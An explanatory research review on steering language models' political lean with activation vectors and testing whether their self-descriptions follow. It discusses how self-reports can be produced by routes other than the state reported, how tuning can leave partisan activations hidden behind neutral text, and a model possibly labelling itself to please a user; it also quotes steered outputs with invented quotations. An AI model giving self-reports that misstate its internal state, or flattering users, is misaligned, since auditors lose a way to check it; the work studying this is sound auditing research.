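# Steering a language model's political lean and testing whether its self-description follows

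## What is steered, what is asked, and what would count as introspection

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Researchers have used it to push models' answers on political questions to the left or to the right. If someone then asks a steered model about its own politics, that answer may change too. The model might be detecting its own altered state, or it might be inferring its politics from text it has just produced, as any reader could. The steering might also have only made a word like "conservative" more likely. The cause matters to anyone who audits language models, because asking a model about itself is easy but is informative only if the answer depends on the property being asked about.

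In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, complete a sentence beginning "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". With a vector added that pushed toward Republican language, the model wrote that the rise would cost the average American family about $1,200 a year, and credited the figure to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. With the vector reversed, it wrote of long-term benefits for workers and credited the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. A test of self-description could keep the rightward vector in place and ask, "Politically, are you liberal or conservative?" Tam did not ask this question, but the model might hypothetically answer "conservative", where without the vector it would have declined to pick a side. The meaning of that answer would depend on how the vector produced it.

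### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. The numbers are called activations, and the list for a token, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

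One can treat a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some directions in that space turn out to track recognisable properties of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model, recorded the activations, and trained a logistic regression at each layer to predict the author's party. The trained weights form a direction, ω̂. The dot product of the activations h with that direction gives a single number for each text:

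s = h · ω̂

The higher s is, the more the activations resemble those for Republican tweets rather than Democratic ones. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic tweet about 94.5% of the time.

A probe only reads activations, and its accuracy leaves open whether the model makes any use of what the probe finds. Steering tests that by writing to them. During generation the experimenter replaces h at a chosen layer with

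h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the dose, sets the size and sign of the push. Researchers also call this injecting a vector. The later layers process h′ exactly as they would have processed h. In the minimum-wage example v pointed along ω̂, and the change amounted to 20% of the length of h. Tam intervened at layer 18 because the partisan direction was already stable there and enough layers remained to act on the change.

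### Score, lean and self-description

An experimenter can measure three things in a steered model. The internal score, s, is the position of the model's activations along a political direction. The political lean is the left or right tendency of the model's answers to political questions, measured without asking the model to describe itself. The self-description is what the model outputs when asked about its own politics, whether a sentence, a label or a number on a scale. Steering can change each of these, and none can safely be used in place of another.

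Putting h′ into the formula for s gives h · ω̂ + α(v · ω̂), so at the layer where the vector is added, the shift in the score depends only on the dose and on how far the two directions align. It doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up by Tam, reports that adding narrower political directions to the same model shifted its score but left its prose balanced.

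A model's political lean can differ from its self-description even without steering. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT, when asked directly, answers that it has no political orientation, yet questionnaires and other tests tend to place its answers left of centre. Steering can shift the lean. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), it moved Llama 3.1 8B's position on a political compass questionnaire, and vectors taken from English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Steering can also shift self-descriptions, though the evidence comes from subjects other than politics. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering along the probe for a concept moved a model's numerical self-rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 model-concept pairs.

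*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint measurement, though its subject is risk-taking. It added the same vectors at the same strengths to four open-weight models while they played games and while they filled in questionnaires about personality and appetite for risk. In the games, the model could turn over more cards, or pump up a balloon further, for more reward and more risk of loss. The study counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people, or from the matching personality profiles, met this threshold in 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires and in none of 40 on the games. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games met it in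 all 16 behavioural tests, but their typical effect on the questionnaires was no larger than a random vector's.

The two kinds of vector also had little in common. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from one kind whatever it shared with the other, it kept 92–102% of its effect. When they combined one of each with opposite signs, the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69–89% of combinations.

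Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for politics. Some researchers have steered a model's political lean, and others have steered a model on other subjects and asked it about itself. If political lean behaves like risk-taking, the result will depend heavily on where the vector came from. A vector built from descriptions of conservatives could change the label the model gives itself without changing its answer on the minimum wage, while one built from the model's own policy answers could do the reverse. Tam's vector came from politicians' tweets, which are neither, so the risk-taking results give little basis for predicting how it would affect a self-description.

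### Routes from the vector to the report

Suppose that the rightward vector does change both the minimum-wage answer and the self-description. At least three causal chains could produce that result:

- Output inference: vector → altered activations → right-leaning text about the minimum wage → the model processes that text as part of its context → "conservative".
- Direct pull: vector → higher probability for the word "conservative" → "conservative".
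- Introspective tracking: vector → altered political state → something inside the model that represents that state → "conservative".

Output inference is possible because a model's earlier words are part of the input for every later one. Another model shown the same transcript could draw the same conclusion. Asking the question in a fresh conversation, with the steering vector still applied and no earlier answer about the minimum wage, removes most of the opportunity for output inference. The model can still infer the label from its own words if it writes a paragraph about its opinions before giving the label.

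Direct pull is the harder problem for politics. A vector that separates Republican from Democratic tweets may well raise the probability of words associated with Republicans, including "conservative". That word could then appear in the model's self-description even if its policy answers had not shifted, and the description would look accurate if they had. Recent work uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces a correct self-report through a path that does not involve the state being reported.

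The pull may have nothing to do with the vector's content. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a test in which a steered model is asked whether it detected an injected thought. The test measures how much the injection raises "yes" over "no" and compares this with the rise on a control question. A general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole effect. A model with that bias would agree that it is a conservative as readily as it would agree that it is a liberal.

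These chains can operate together. A vector might directly raise the probability of "conservative" a little, and the right-leaning paragraph above the question might raise it further, so evidence for one chain does not rule out the others.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set out four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate "introspective awareness". The experiments injected concepts, mostly single words, but the conditions also apply to politics.

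*Accuracy* requires the description to be true. "Conservative" is accurate only if the model's answers lean right, so an experimenter has to measure the lean separately. *Grounding* requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded. *Internality* requires that causal dependence to run inside the model and not through text it has already produced. *Metacognitive representation* requires the model to have registered the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, so that the self-knowledge doesn't first appear in the output.

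Output inference can meet the conditions of accuracy and grounding, since the text depends on the altered activations, but it fails internality because the model infers its state from that text. Lindsey's example is a model steered to obsess over a concept, which may recognise the obsession after writing a few sentences.

Direct pull fails a different condition depending on what the word "conservative" describes. If it describes the lean of the model's answers, the report is ungrounded, because an experimenter could bring the answers back to neutral by other means, leave the pull on the label in place, and still get the same word. If it describes a rightward push in the activations, the report does depend on that push, and by an internal path, so only the metacognitive condition excludes it. Lindsey illustrates that condition with a very similar case. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons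 that drive a model to output "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love" merely because a noun had to come next and the stimulation favoured that one.

Lindsey tried to avoid this problem by asking questions that the injected word does not itself answer, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The question "Are you liberal or conservative?" does not avoid it, because one of the two options nearly names what the vector represents. Lindsey also leaves open whether injection experiments can extend from concepts to propensities and preferences, and a political lean is a propensity.

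Introspective tracking can satisfy accuracy, grounding and internality. The metacognitive condition is much harder to establish, and Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate reports alone cannot establish it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which would detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as such. The political equivalent is a circuit that outputs "conservative" whenever the score s passes a threshold. Its reports would be grounded in the score and useful to an auditor. But reading activations is not enough for introspection, since every computation in a language model does that. As Singh and colleagues point out, nobody takes a model's ability to classify the sentiment of a sentence as evidence that it introspects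 on sentiment. They conclude that behavioural tests need support from evidence about the model's internal organisation.

### Inference as a form of self-knowledge

Some researchers count conclusions that a model draws from its own text as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their example is sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The model has no direct access to this setting, but it can produce some text, judge how conventional or unusual it is, and estimate the temperature. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

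Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like a person waking up, reading a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and announcing a fever. They reserve the term "introspection" for a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did. A steered model that infers its conservatism from its own minimum-wage argument has introspected by Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but the stricter definition also requires it to do better than an outside model that reads the same transcript.

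Philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about people. Gilbert Ryle suggested that self-knowledge differs at most in degree from knowledge of others, because each person is always present to observe their own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) also lists philosophers, including Dretske, Byrne and Lawlor, who hold that self-knowledge can be privileged even if it rests on inference. On another account, associated with Gareth Evans, people discover their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than their own minds. To find out whether they expect a third world war, they consider whether one will happen, and their answer tells them what they believe.

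A steered model could do something comparable by working through policy questions internally and reporting the position it reaches. The report would depend on the lean itself and need no visible text, so it could meet Lindsey's first three conditions without the model representing its own state. Singh and colleagues make a related point about models that may predict their own behaviour by simulating their own processing. This gives them privileged access, meaning information that the input alone does not provide, but no representation of their states as states.

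A political lean also fits poorly with the strict philosophical sense of introspection, which covers current or very recent mental states. A lean is a tendency across many questions, so it is more like a character trait than a passing thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), contemporary philosophers generally doubt that people can directly introspect their traits, and on some accounts people learn about their own traits much as they learn about other people's. A voter who calls herself conservative after thinking over how she has voted has learned something true about herself by a reasonable method. A model that labels itself after processing its own argument against the minimum wage may have self-knowledge of that kind. An auditor who already has the transcript would learn little from the label, but a report that drew directly on the activations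 could reveal a lean before any of it appeared in the text.

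## Finding and pushing the liberal–conservative direction

To test whether a model's self-description follows its political lean, researchers need a vector that reliably shifts that lean. They have built such vectors from the names of US lawmakers, lawmakers' tweets, and texts labeled liberal or conservative. Each vector moved the models' answers, though less evenly than the best examples suggest. None was built from the model's own opinions, so it is unclear whether they change the model's own politics or its portrayal of someone else's.

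### Lawmakers' names and voting records

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a political direction in three chat models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). They gave each model 552 prompts, one for each lawmaker associated with the 116th US Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the model's activations on the prompt alone, so the name was nearly the only information the model had about the politician.

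They read those activations at the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one and add their output to the residual stream. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads. The probe had to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate by fitting a statistical model to the record of who voted which way on which bill. The score's first dimension runs from −1 for the most liberal lawmakers to 1 for the most conservative. For each head, a ridge regression finds the weights θ that minimise

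Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where xᵢ is the head's output for lawmaker i and yᵢ is that lawmaker's score. The first term grows with the prediction errors. The second grows with the weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of a few hundred names.

The researchers trained the probes on half the lawmakers and tested them on the other half, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when a probe ranks everyone correctly. The best single heads reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best heads reached only about 0.15. More flexible non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones.

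Party membership could account for much of this. If the two parties were equal in size and every Republican scored to the right of every Democrat, a probe that sorted lawmakers perfectly by party but ordered them at random within each party would already reach a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.87, it would need a correlation of only about 0.5 within each party. The direction probably carries some information about how conservative a given Republican is, but party membership accounts for most of the correlation.

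The probes learned something more general than a list of lawmakers' scores. Without retraining, they ranked 400 news outlets by slant, and the results had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which uses politically balanced panels to rate articles. They did worse on 411 political parties around the world. The overall correlation in Llama 2 was 0.531, with values above 0.8 for New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and negative values for some countries.

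### How far the essays moved

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues selected between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads and replaced each head's output, at every token the model generated, with

x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, which puts the push on a comparable scale across heads. The models wrote short statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech, and each reply began "Regarding [issue], I believe that". Seven doses from −30 to 30 and six choices of how many heads to steer produced 1,134 essays across the three models. GPT-4o then rated the slant of each essay from 1 to 7. On a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, three of them Democrats, four independents and three Republicans. (The published rating prompt labels 7 "strongly liberal", but the results treat higher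 numbers as more conservative. The sample essays confirm that positive doses pushed right.)

The dose correlated with the rated slant at 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. All three models leaned liberal without steering. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and weaker but still positive on free speech and trust in science. Beyond a dose of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of responses were coherent.

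A shift in the average rating doesn't show whether individual essays are consistent. At a dose of 20, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The steering had added a conservative position without removing the liberal one. If that model called itself conservative, it would be hard to tell whether the description was accurate.

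The effect also depended on which layers were steered. In Llama 2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between dose and slant, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. This is mild evidence against the idea that the vector mainly raises the probability of conservative words, because steering near the output should do that at least as well as steering earlier. Yet one head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores almost as well as the best head in the model (0.840 against 0.854), which shows that a head can predict politics well without being useful for steering.

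### Tweets, reversals and failures

Tam's probe on Llama 3.1 8B read the residual stream, not single heads, and learned from what politicians had written rather than from their names. The partisan signal was barely present in the first five layers and had largely settled by layer 14. The probe's 94.5% success rate in ranking pairs of tweets at layer 18 is known as its AUC, usually written as 0.945. (Cross-validation gave 0.935.)

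The model did much worse when Tam asked it which party a tweet's author belonged to, getting 64.4% right. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but they can be roughly compared. The two parties' scores lie 1.94 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between two bell curves that far apart would sort about 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore contain political information that the model's direct answers don't reflect. A steered model could likewise carry a strong partisan signal and still give an uninformative answer about its own politics.

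Tam tested 150 prompts at doses of 15–30% of the length of h. At 15%, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage under leftward steering, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a Republican congressman, under rightward steering. Steering also changed some answers to questions with no obvious politics. Asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under leftward steering, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa under rightward steering. Its advice on which car to buy did not become partisan.

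Steering failed on other prompts. Enlarging the Supreme Court is mainly a Democratic idea, but with leftward steering the model completed "Packing the Supreme Court would be" with "a 'grave threat' to democracy", in a quotation it invented for Barack Obama. With rightward steering, it called the idea "a power grab by Trump" and then explained that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. Steering in either direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, with one completion citing a Democratic senator and the other a group of medical charities. Tam gives examples but no lean score for the 150 completions, so it is hard to know how common such failures were.

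Removing the partisan component did not guarantee neutrality either. With its projection on ω̂ set to zero, the model still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". An experimenter who wants a neutral comparison should therefore measure the model's answers.

### The best probe may not be the best vector

Tam also tried a simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but ordinary noise could produce the same gap even if the parties differed along only one dimension.

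In a simplified example, the model represents each tweet with two independent numbers. The first tracks party slogans, with party averages 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each party. The second tracks a noisier trait, such as combativeness, with averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 4. Assume both numbers follow bell curves within each party. The mean difference is (1, 2), so a probe that uses it as weights gives the second number twice the weight of the first and has an AUC of about 0.67. The best linear probe divides each number's mean difference by that number's variance, which gives weights of 4 and 0.125 and an AUC of about 0.93.

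Adding the probe direction to the activations changes almost nothing except the slogans, while adding the mean difference changes both numbers in the same proportion as they differ between Republican and Democratic tweets. In this example, a push along the mean difference moves the probe's score less than half as far as a push of the same length along the probe direction, but it could well change the text more.

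Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared such directions in three models. They varied a single setting, λ, in

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, which suits a probe, and a very large λ gives back the mean difference. They compared every direction at the same side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so politics could behave differently, and for sentiment some directions between the two extremes steered better still.

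A mean difference can be a weak way to steer a model's political lean. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) had five models respond to political statements and tried to use a mean difference to strengthen each statement's lean in the response. A judge model preferred the steered response to the unsteered one in 13.7% of left-leaning cases and 10.7% of right-leaning ones, with ties counted as failures. Prompting the model to express the lean more strongly succeeded in 75.8% and 67.9% of cases, respectively. Political stance also generalised less well than sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 directions fitted on some topics captured about 58% of the difference between the two sides on a new topic, compared with 85% for sentiment.

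An experimenter should therefore build both kinds of vector and choose between them by their effect on political answers. It also helps to keep both for the self-description test, because if self-descriptions change more under the vector that moves the probe's score than under the one that moves the answers, the model is unlikely to be reporting its lean.

### Steering a questionnaire

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used mean differences because earlier work had found them more effective than probe weights. It computed them from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and added them to 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. It measured lean with the Political Compass Test, in which the model agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions and receives separate scores for economic and social views. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings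 of the instructions.

Using the English vectors in other languages sometimes produced many unusable answers. At a dose of 25, liberal steering in Turkish raised the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. Conservative steering in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. When so many answers are missing, a change in the model's overall position may partly reflect which questions it still answered.

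A single left–right vector can also combine views that such a questionnaire tries to measure separately. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social views. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Pushing the model "left" on the economy at the early layer could therefore also push it towards civil authority.

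When Hu and colleagues steered a model to the right and asked about taxing the rich, its likely next words turned negative in the middle layers, but in the last two layers they changed to the start of a reply calling the question subjective. Chat models have learned to avoid taking political sides, and that habit could hide a successful change in lean from someone who asks the model to describe its politics.

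### Whose politics does the vector encode?

"Conservative" could describe a text's author, the user in the conversation, a speaker whom the model is imitating, or the model itself. The three main vectors are based on text authors or imitated speakers. Kim and colleagues asked models to speak for named politicians, Tam used tweets with known authors, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used texts with political labels.

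Tam goes further and describes the direction as part of the model's representation of its user, but the experiments do not establish this. Tam trained and tested the direction on the authors of political tweets, all of them politicians. It might also work for users, since they write their own messages in an ordinary chat. Whether it represents the user would matter if someone asked a steered model about its politics. A model that represented its user as conservative might call itself conservative to be agreeable, or it might describe its own politics as before and change its guess about the user.

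Kim and colleagues ran their probe over each word of a balanced essay on immigration that Mistral had written without steering. The reading was liberal where the essay gave supporters' arguments and conservative where it gave opponents' arguments. The model's own opinion, if it had one, presumably did not change between paragraphs, so the direction seems to track the viewpoint that the text is currently expressing. This is some of the best evidence on the question, but it consists of only a few examples.

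Tam's failures fit this reading. Under rightward steering, the model quoted a Republican congressman and produced an article under a conservative columnist's byline. Under leftward steering on the Supreme Court, it chose a Democratic speaker, Obama, but gave him the wrong side of the argument. The vector seems to select a partisan voice more reliably than a partisan position. A model steered this way might therefore answer "I am a conservative" as an imitation of a columnist rather than a description of itself.

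Models can represent a speaker's views separately from other judgements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction for what people in a historical era believed was nearly perpendicular to the direction for what is true. Nobody has shown that these models have a political stance separate from the speakers they can imitate, so politics has no known equivalent of the truth direction. A vector built from the model's own answers to policy questions that name no speaker would come closer to such a stance. Kocielnik and colleagues' results on risk-taking suggest that this vector could behave quite differently from one built from descriptions.

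### A warning from rival ethical theories

A vector can have a large effect on its target without being specific to it. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations under an instruction to apply the theory and its activations under a neutral instruction. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each theory.

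Instructing the model in words raised the requested theory's score and lowered its rival's, with a gap between the two changes of 0.75 to 1. The vectors moved both scores in the same way and differed from each other by at most a few hundredths. In some cases the two vectors produced identical answers, word for word. The reason is visible if one writes the vectors as

v₁ = s + d and v₂ = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. The part that separated the theories made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. Most of the rest amounted to a request to apply some ethical theory. The method can produce specific vectors, since those for optimistic and pessimistic tone did separate.

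A political version could easily go wrong in the same way. Someone might subtract activations under "answer neutrally" from activations under "answer as a conservative", and do the same for "answer as a liberal". If both vectors mostly represented "take a political side", either could make the model label itself instead of declining, but which label it chose would depend on something other than the vector. Xu and Sun name political perspectives as a case for their test.

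The three political studies avoid this problem because they contrast left with right directly. Subtracting v₂ from v₁ cancels the shared part and leaves 2d. The remaining direction can still be weak. At its natural size, the direction for the ethical theories had about 10% of the effect of instructions, rising to 25–40% at larger sizes that kept the text usable.

Subtraction also leaves in other differences between the two sides. When Tam broke the partisan direction into narrower features, one of the most important responded to Republican attacks on the administration and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of political fine-tuning, separates neurons that affect stance on all topics from neurons that affect only one. A vector that relies heavily on a few talking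 points could still look like a general shift to the right when tested on a short list of prompts.

### Checks before asking for a self-report

These results suggest what an experimenter should establish about a vector before asking the model anything about itself.

- The model's answers should move left and right with the sign of the dose, and further at larger doses, on questions that played no part in building the vector. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), for example, builds its vectors from Political Compass statements, so the same statements could not provide an independent test of them.
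- The experimenter should look at each question as well as the average. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 and found that steering is more reliable when the individual training examples point in similar directions and the two classes separate clearly along the vector. Both can be measured before any steering.
- Random vectors of the same size need testing at every dose. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. Several random vectors are better than one.
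- Coherence, refusals and changes on unrelated text should be similar across the vectors under comparison. The raw doses cannot show this: an α of 20 in one study and 0.2 in another refer to different units and different parts of the network.
- A conservative vector should have a different effect from its nearest rivals, such as vectors for partisanship in general, for party membership without ideology, or for an angry tone.
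- The effect on the model's answers should survive the removal of directions for the user's politics and for a quoted speaker's. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) offers a template. It builds separate directions for the influence of a cited source and of the user, and subtracts from each the part that lies along the model's assistant persona.

One more check concerns the words "liberal" and "conservative" themselves. At the end of the network, the score for each possible next word is the dot product of the final activations with a vector u for that word. If the steering vector v reached the end unchanged, it would shift the balance between the two labels by roughly

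α v · (u_conservative − u_liberal)

ignoring the rescaling that models apply along the way. An experimenter can calculate this number in advance, remove the part of v that produces it, and see whether the policy answers still move. The later layers could still turn what remains into a preference for one label, so the check catches only the most direct form of the pull.

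## Moving the internal score while the text stays neutral

A model's internal score can move without any obvious change in the politics of its text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam pushed a chat model's activations along partisan directions, and the model kept writing balanced answers. If a model steered this way called itself conservative, it could not have inferred the label from right-leaning text, because it had not written any. But chat models also learn to say they have no political opinions, and may say so regardless of their activations.

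### Before and after alignment training

Tam compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model was trained only to predict text. The tuned model, the Instruct version used in the earlier experiments, was also trained to follow instructions and went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Tam gave both models 84 prompts, on subjects from abortion and the Vietnam War to cooking a steak, and scored their layer-18 activations along the partisan direction found from congressional tweets.

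The base model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253, a range of 1.753, while the tuned model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. The base model called Medicare for All "a disaster" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments for and against abortion access.

The narrower range does not show that tuning reduced the model's partisanship, because Tam trained the probe on the tuned model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. The prompt format may also have narrowed the range. The tuned model's replies read like chat answers, which suggests that Tam wrapped its prompts in the markers that chat models expect. If so, and if Tam took the score at the last token, every prompt ended in the same token, which alone would pull the scores together.

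Even without steering, the tuned model's score is a poor measure of its text's political lean. Its average score was 0.169, more Republican than the average Republican tweet's 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. The feature that contributed most to the score responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature. The tuned model writes in the same style, which makes its score slightly Republican.

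That feature explains only about 0.03 of the 0.169. A constant that the autoencoder adds for every prompt explains another 0.114. Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets, but that average must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so it cannot account for the full 0.114.

### Steering with single features

Tam then steered both models with five features. One responds to attacks on the Biden administration, one to progressive advocacy, and three mainly to style. For each feature, Tam multiplied a vector of length 1 by a dose of −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6 and added the result at layer 18 while the model completed 12 prompts. With the full probe direction as a control, this gave 360 completions per model.

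When steered along the anti-Biden feature at a dose of 6, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes are "a joke", while the tuned model wrote that they are "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". When steered along the progressive feature, the base model called the programmes a moral imperative, and the tuned model again described their aims. Neither model changed its advice about steak. Tam concludes that RLHF leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text.

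The examples support a weaker conclusion. Without steering, the base model already called the diversity programmes "not only a good idea" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and it repeated the phrase about abortion under progressive steering. Only "a joke" is a clear reversal. Tam does not score the lean of the completions, so it is unclear how often steering changed the base model's position or how often the tuned model resisted.

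### What the score shift can show

The internal score moved by exactly the same amount in both models:

| Direction added | Shift in score at α = 6 |
|---|---|
| Full probe direction | 12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Formal discourse | 0.44 |
| Energy, taxes and spending style | 1.29 |
| Institutional voice | −1.16 |

This shift follows arithmetically from the formula for s and would be the same if the push had no effect on any later layer. It therefore does not support Tam's conclusion that the tuned model's representations still respond to steering even though its text does not.

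To find out what the later layers do, an experimenter has to take a reading further on. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates two effects of steering on a model's output: the added vector itself, which the residual stream carries forward, and everything else that changes as a result. The same split works at any later layer L. If d̂ is the direction added at layer 18 and ω_L is the partisan direction at layer L, the score there shifts by

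Δs_L = α(d̂ · ω_L) + r · ω_L

where r is the change in what the layers in between have added. The first term is arithmetic again. The second shows whether those layers amplified the push, left it alone or cancelled it. If it were large in the base model and close to zero in the tuned one, Tam's account would have much better support.

A stricter test is whether the model uses the altered value as it would use a real one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to write down the state of a puzzle after each move. They then altered the activations for one written state without changing the text. The next step followed the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random alterations. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The political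 equivalent would be a single rightward edit that makes a model more likely to support a tax cut and less likely to support a tax rise.

In the same study, ordinary steering vectors did not reproduce natural states. In a Llama model, the vector that worked was 26 times as long as the change it was supposed to imitate, and at the natural length it did almost nothing. Tam's doses were also large compared with natural differences. A shift of 1.46 is almost nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweet. The table may use a doubled scale, since a dose of 6 along a direction of length 1 should move the score by 6, not 12, but even then the shift would be more than four times the gap. The steered model may therefore have been in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

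### Why the same model could be steered before

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam had changed this tuned model's text with the full partisan direction. The anti-Biden feature moved the score about an eighth as far, and would have needed a dose of about 49 to match the full direction.

The doses are also hard to compare. The earlier pushes were 15–30% of the length of the activations, and a dose of 6 falls in that range only if the activations have a length of 20 to 40. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) steered the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with single features for emotions such as awe and horror, using vectors of length 8 to 14 at layer 15, and the emotions appeared in the text. Tam's policy features might therefore also affect this model's writing at a higher dose.

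Prompt format could be a further reason, since a model may stay closer to its trained neutrality when answering a user than when continuing a document. The completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* finish the sentence they were given and often read like web articles, some with bylines. This happened even when Tam removed the partisan component instead of amplifying it, so steering left or right is probably not the cause. The replies in *The Neutral Mask* read like a chatbot's.

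Tam ran the full direction in the second experiment but shows no text from it. If that text was partisan, the neutrality would depend on which direction was pushed and how far, whereas balanced text would make the chat format a more likely cause. So far, the two studies together suggest that tuning made the text less sensitive to two policy features at moderate doses, but they do not show that it blocked partisanship in general.

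### A condition with no lean to read

That weaker finding is still useful for testing self-description. An experimenter could choose a vector and dose that move the score but leave the answers balanced, and then ask the model about its politics. If the label it gave itself changed with the sign of the dose, inference from its own answers could not explain the change.

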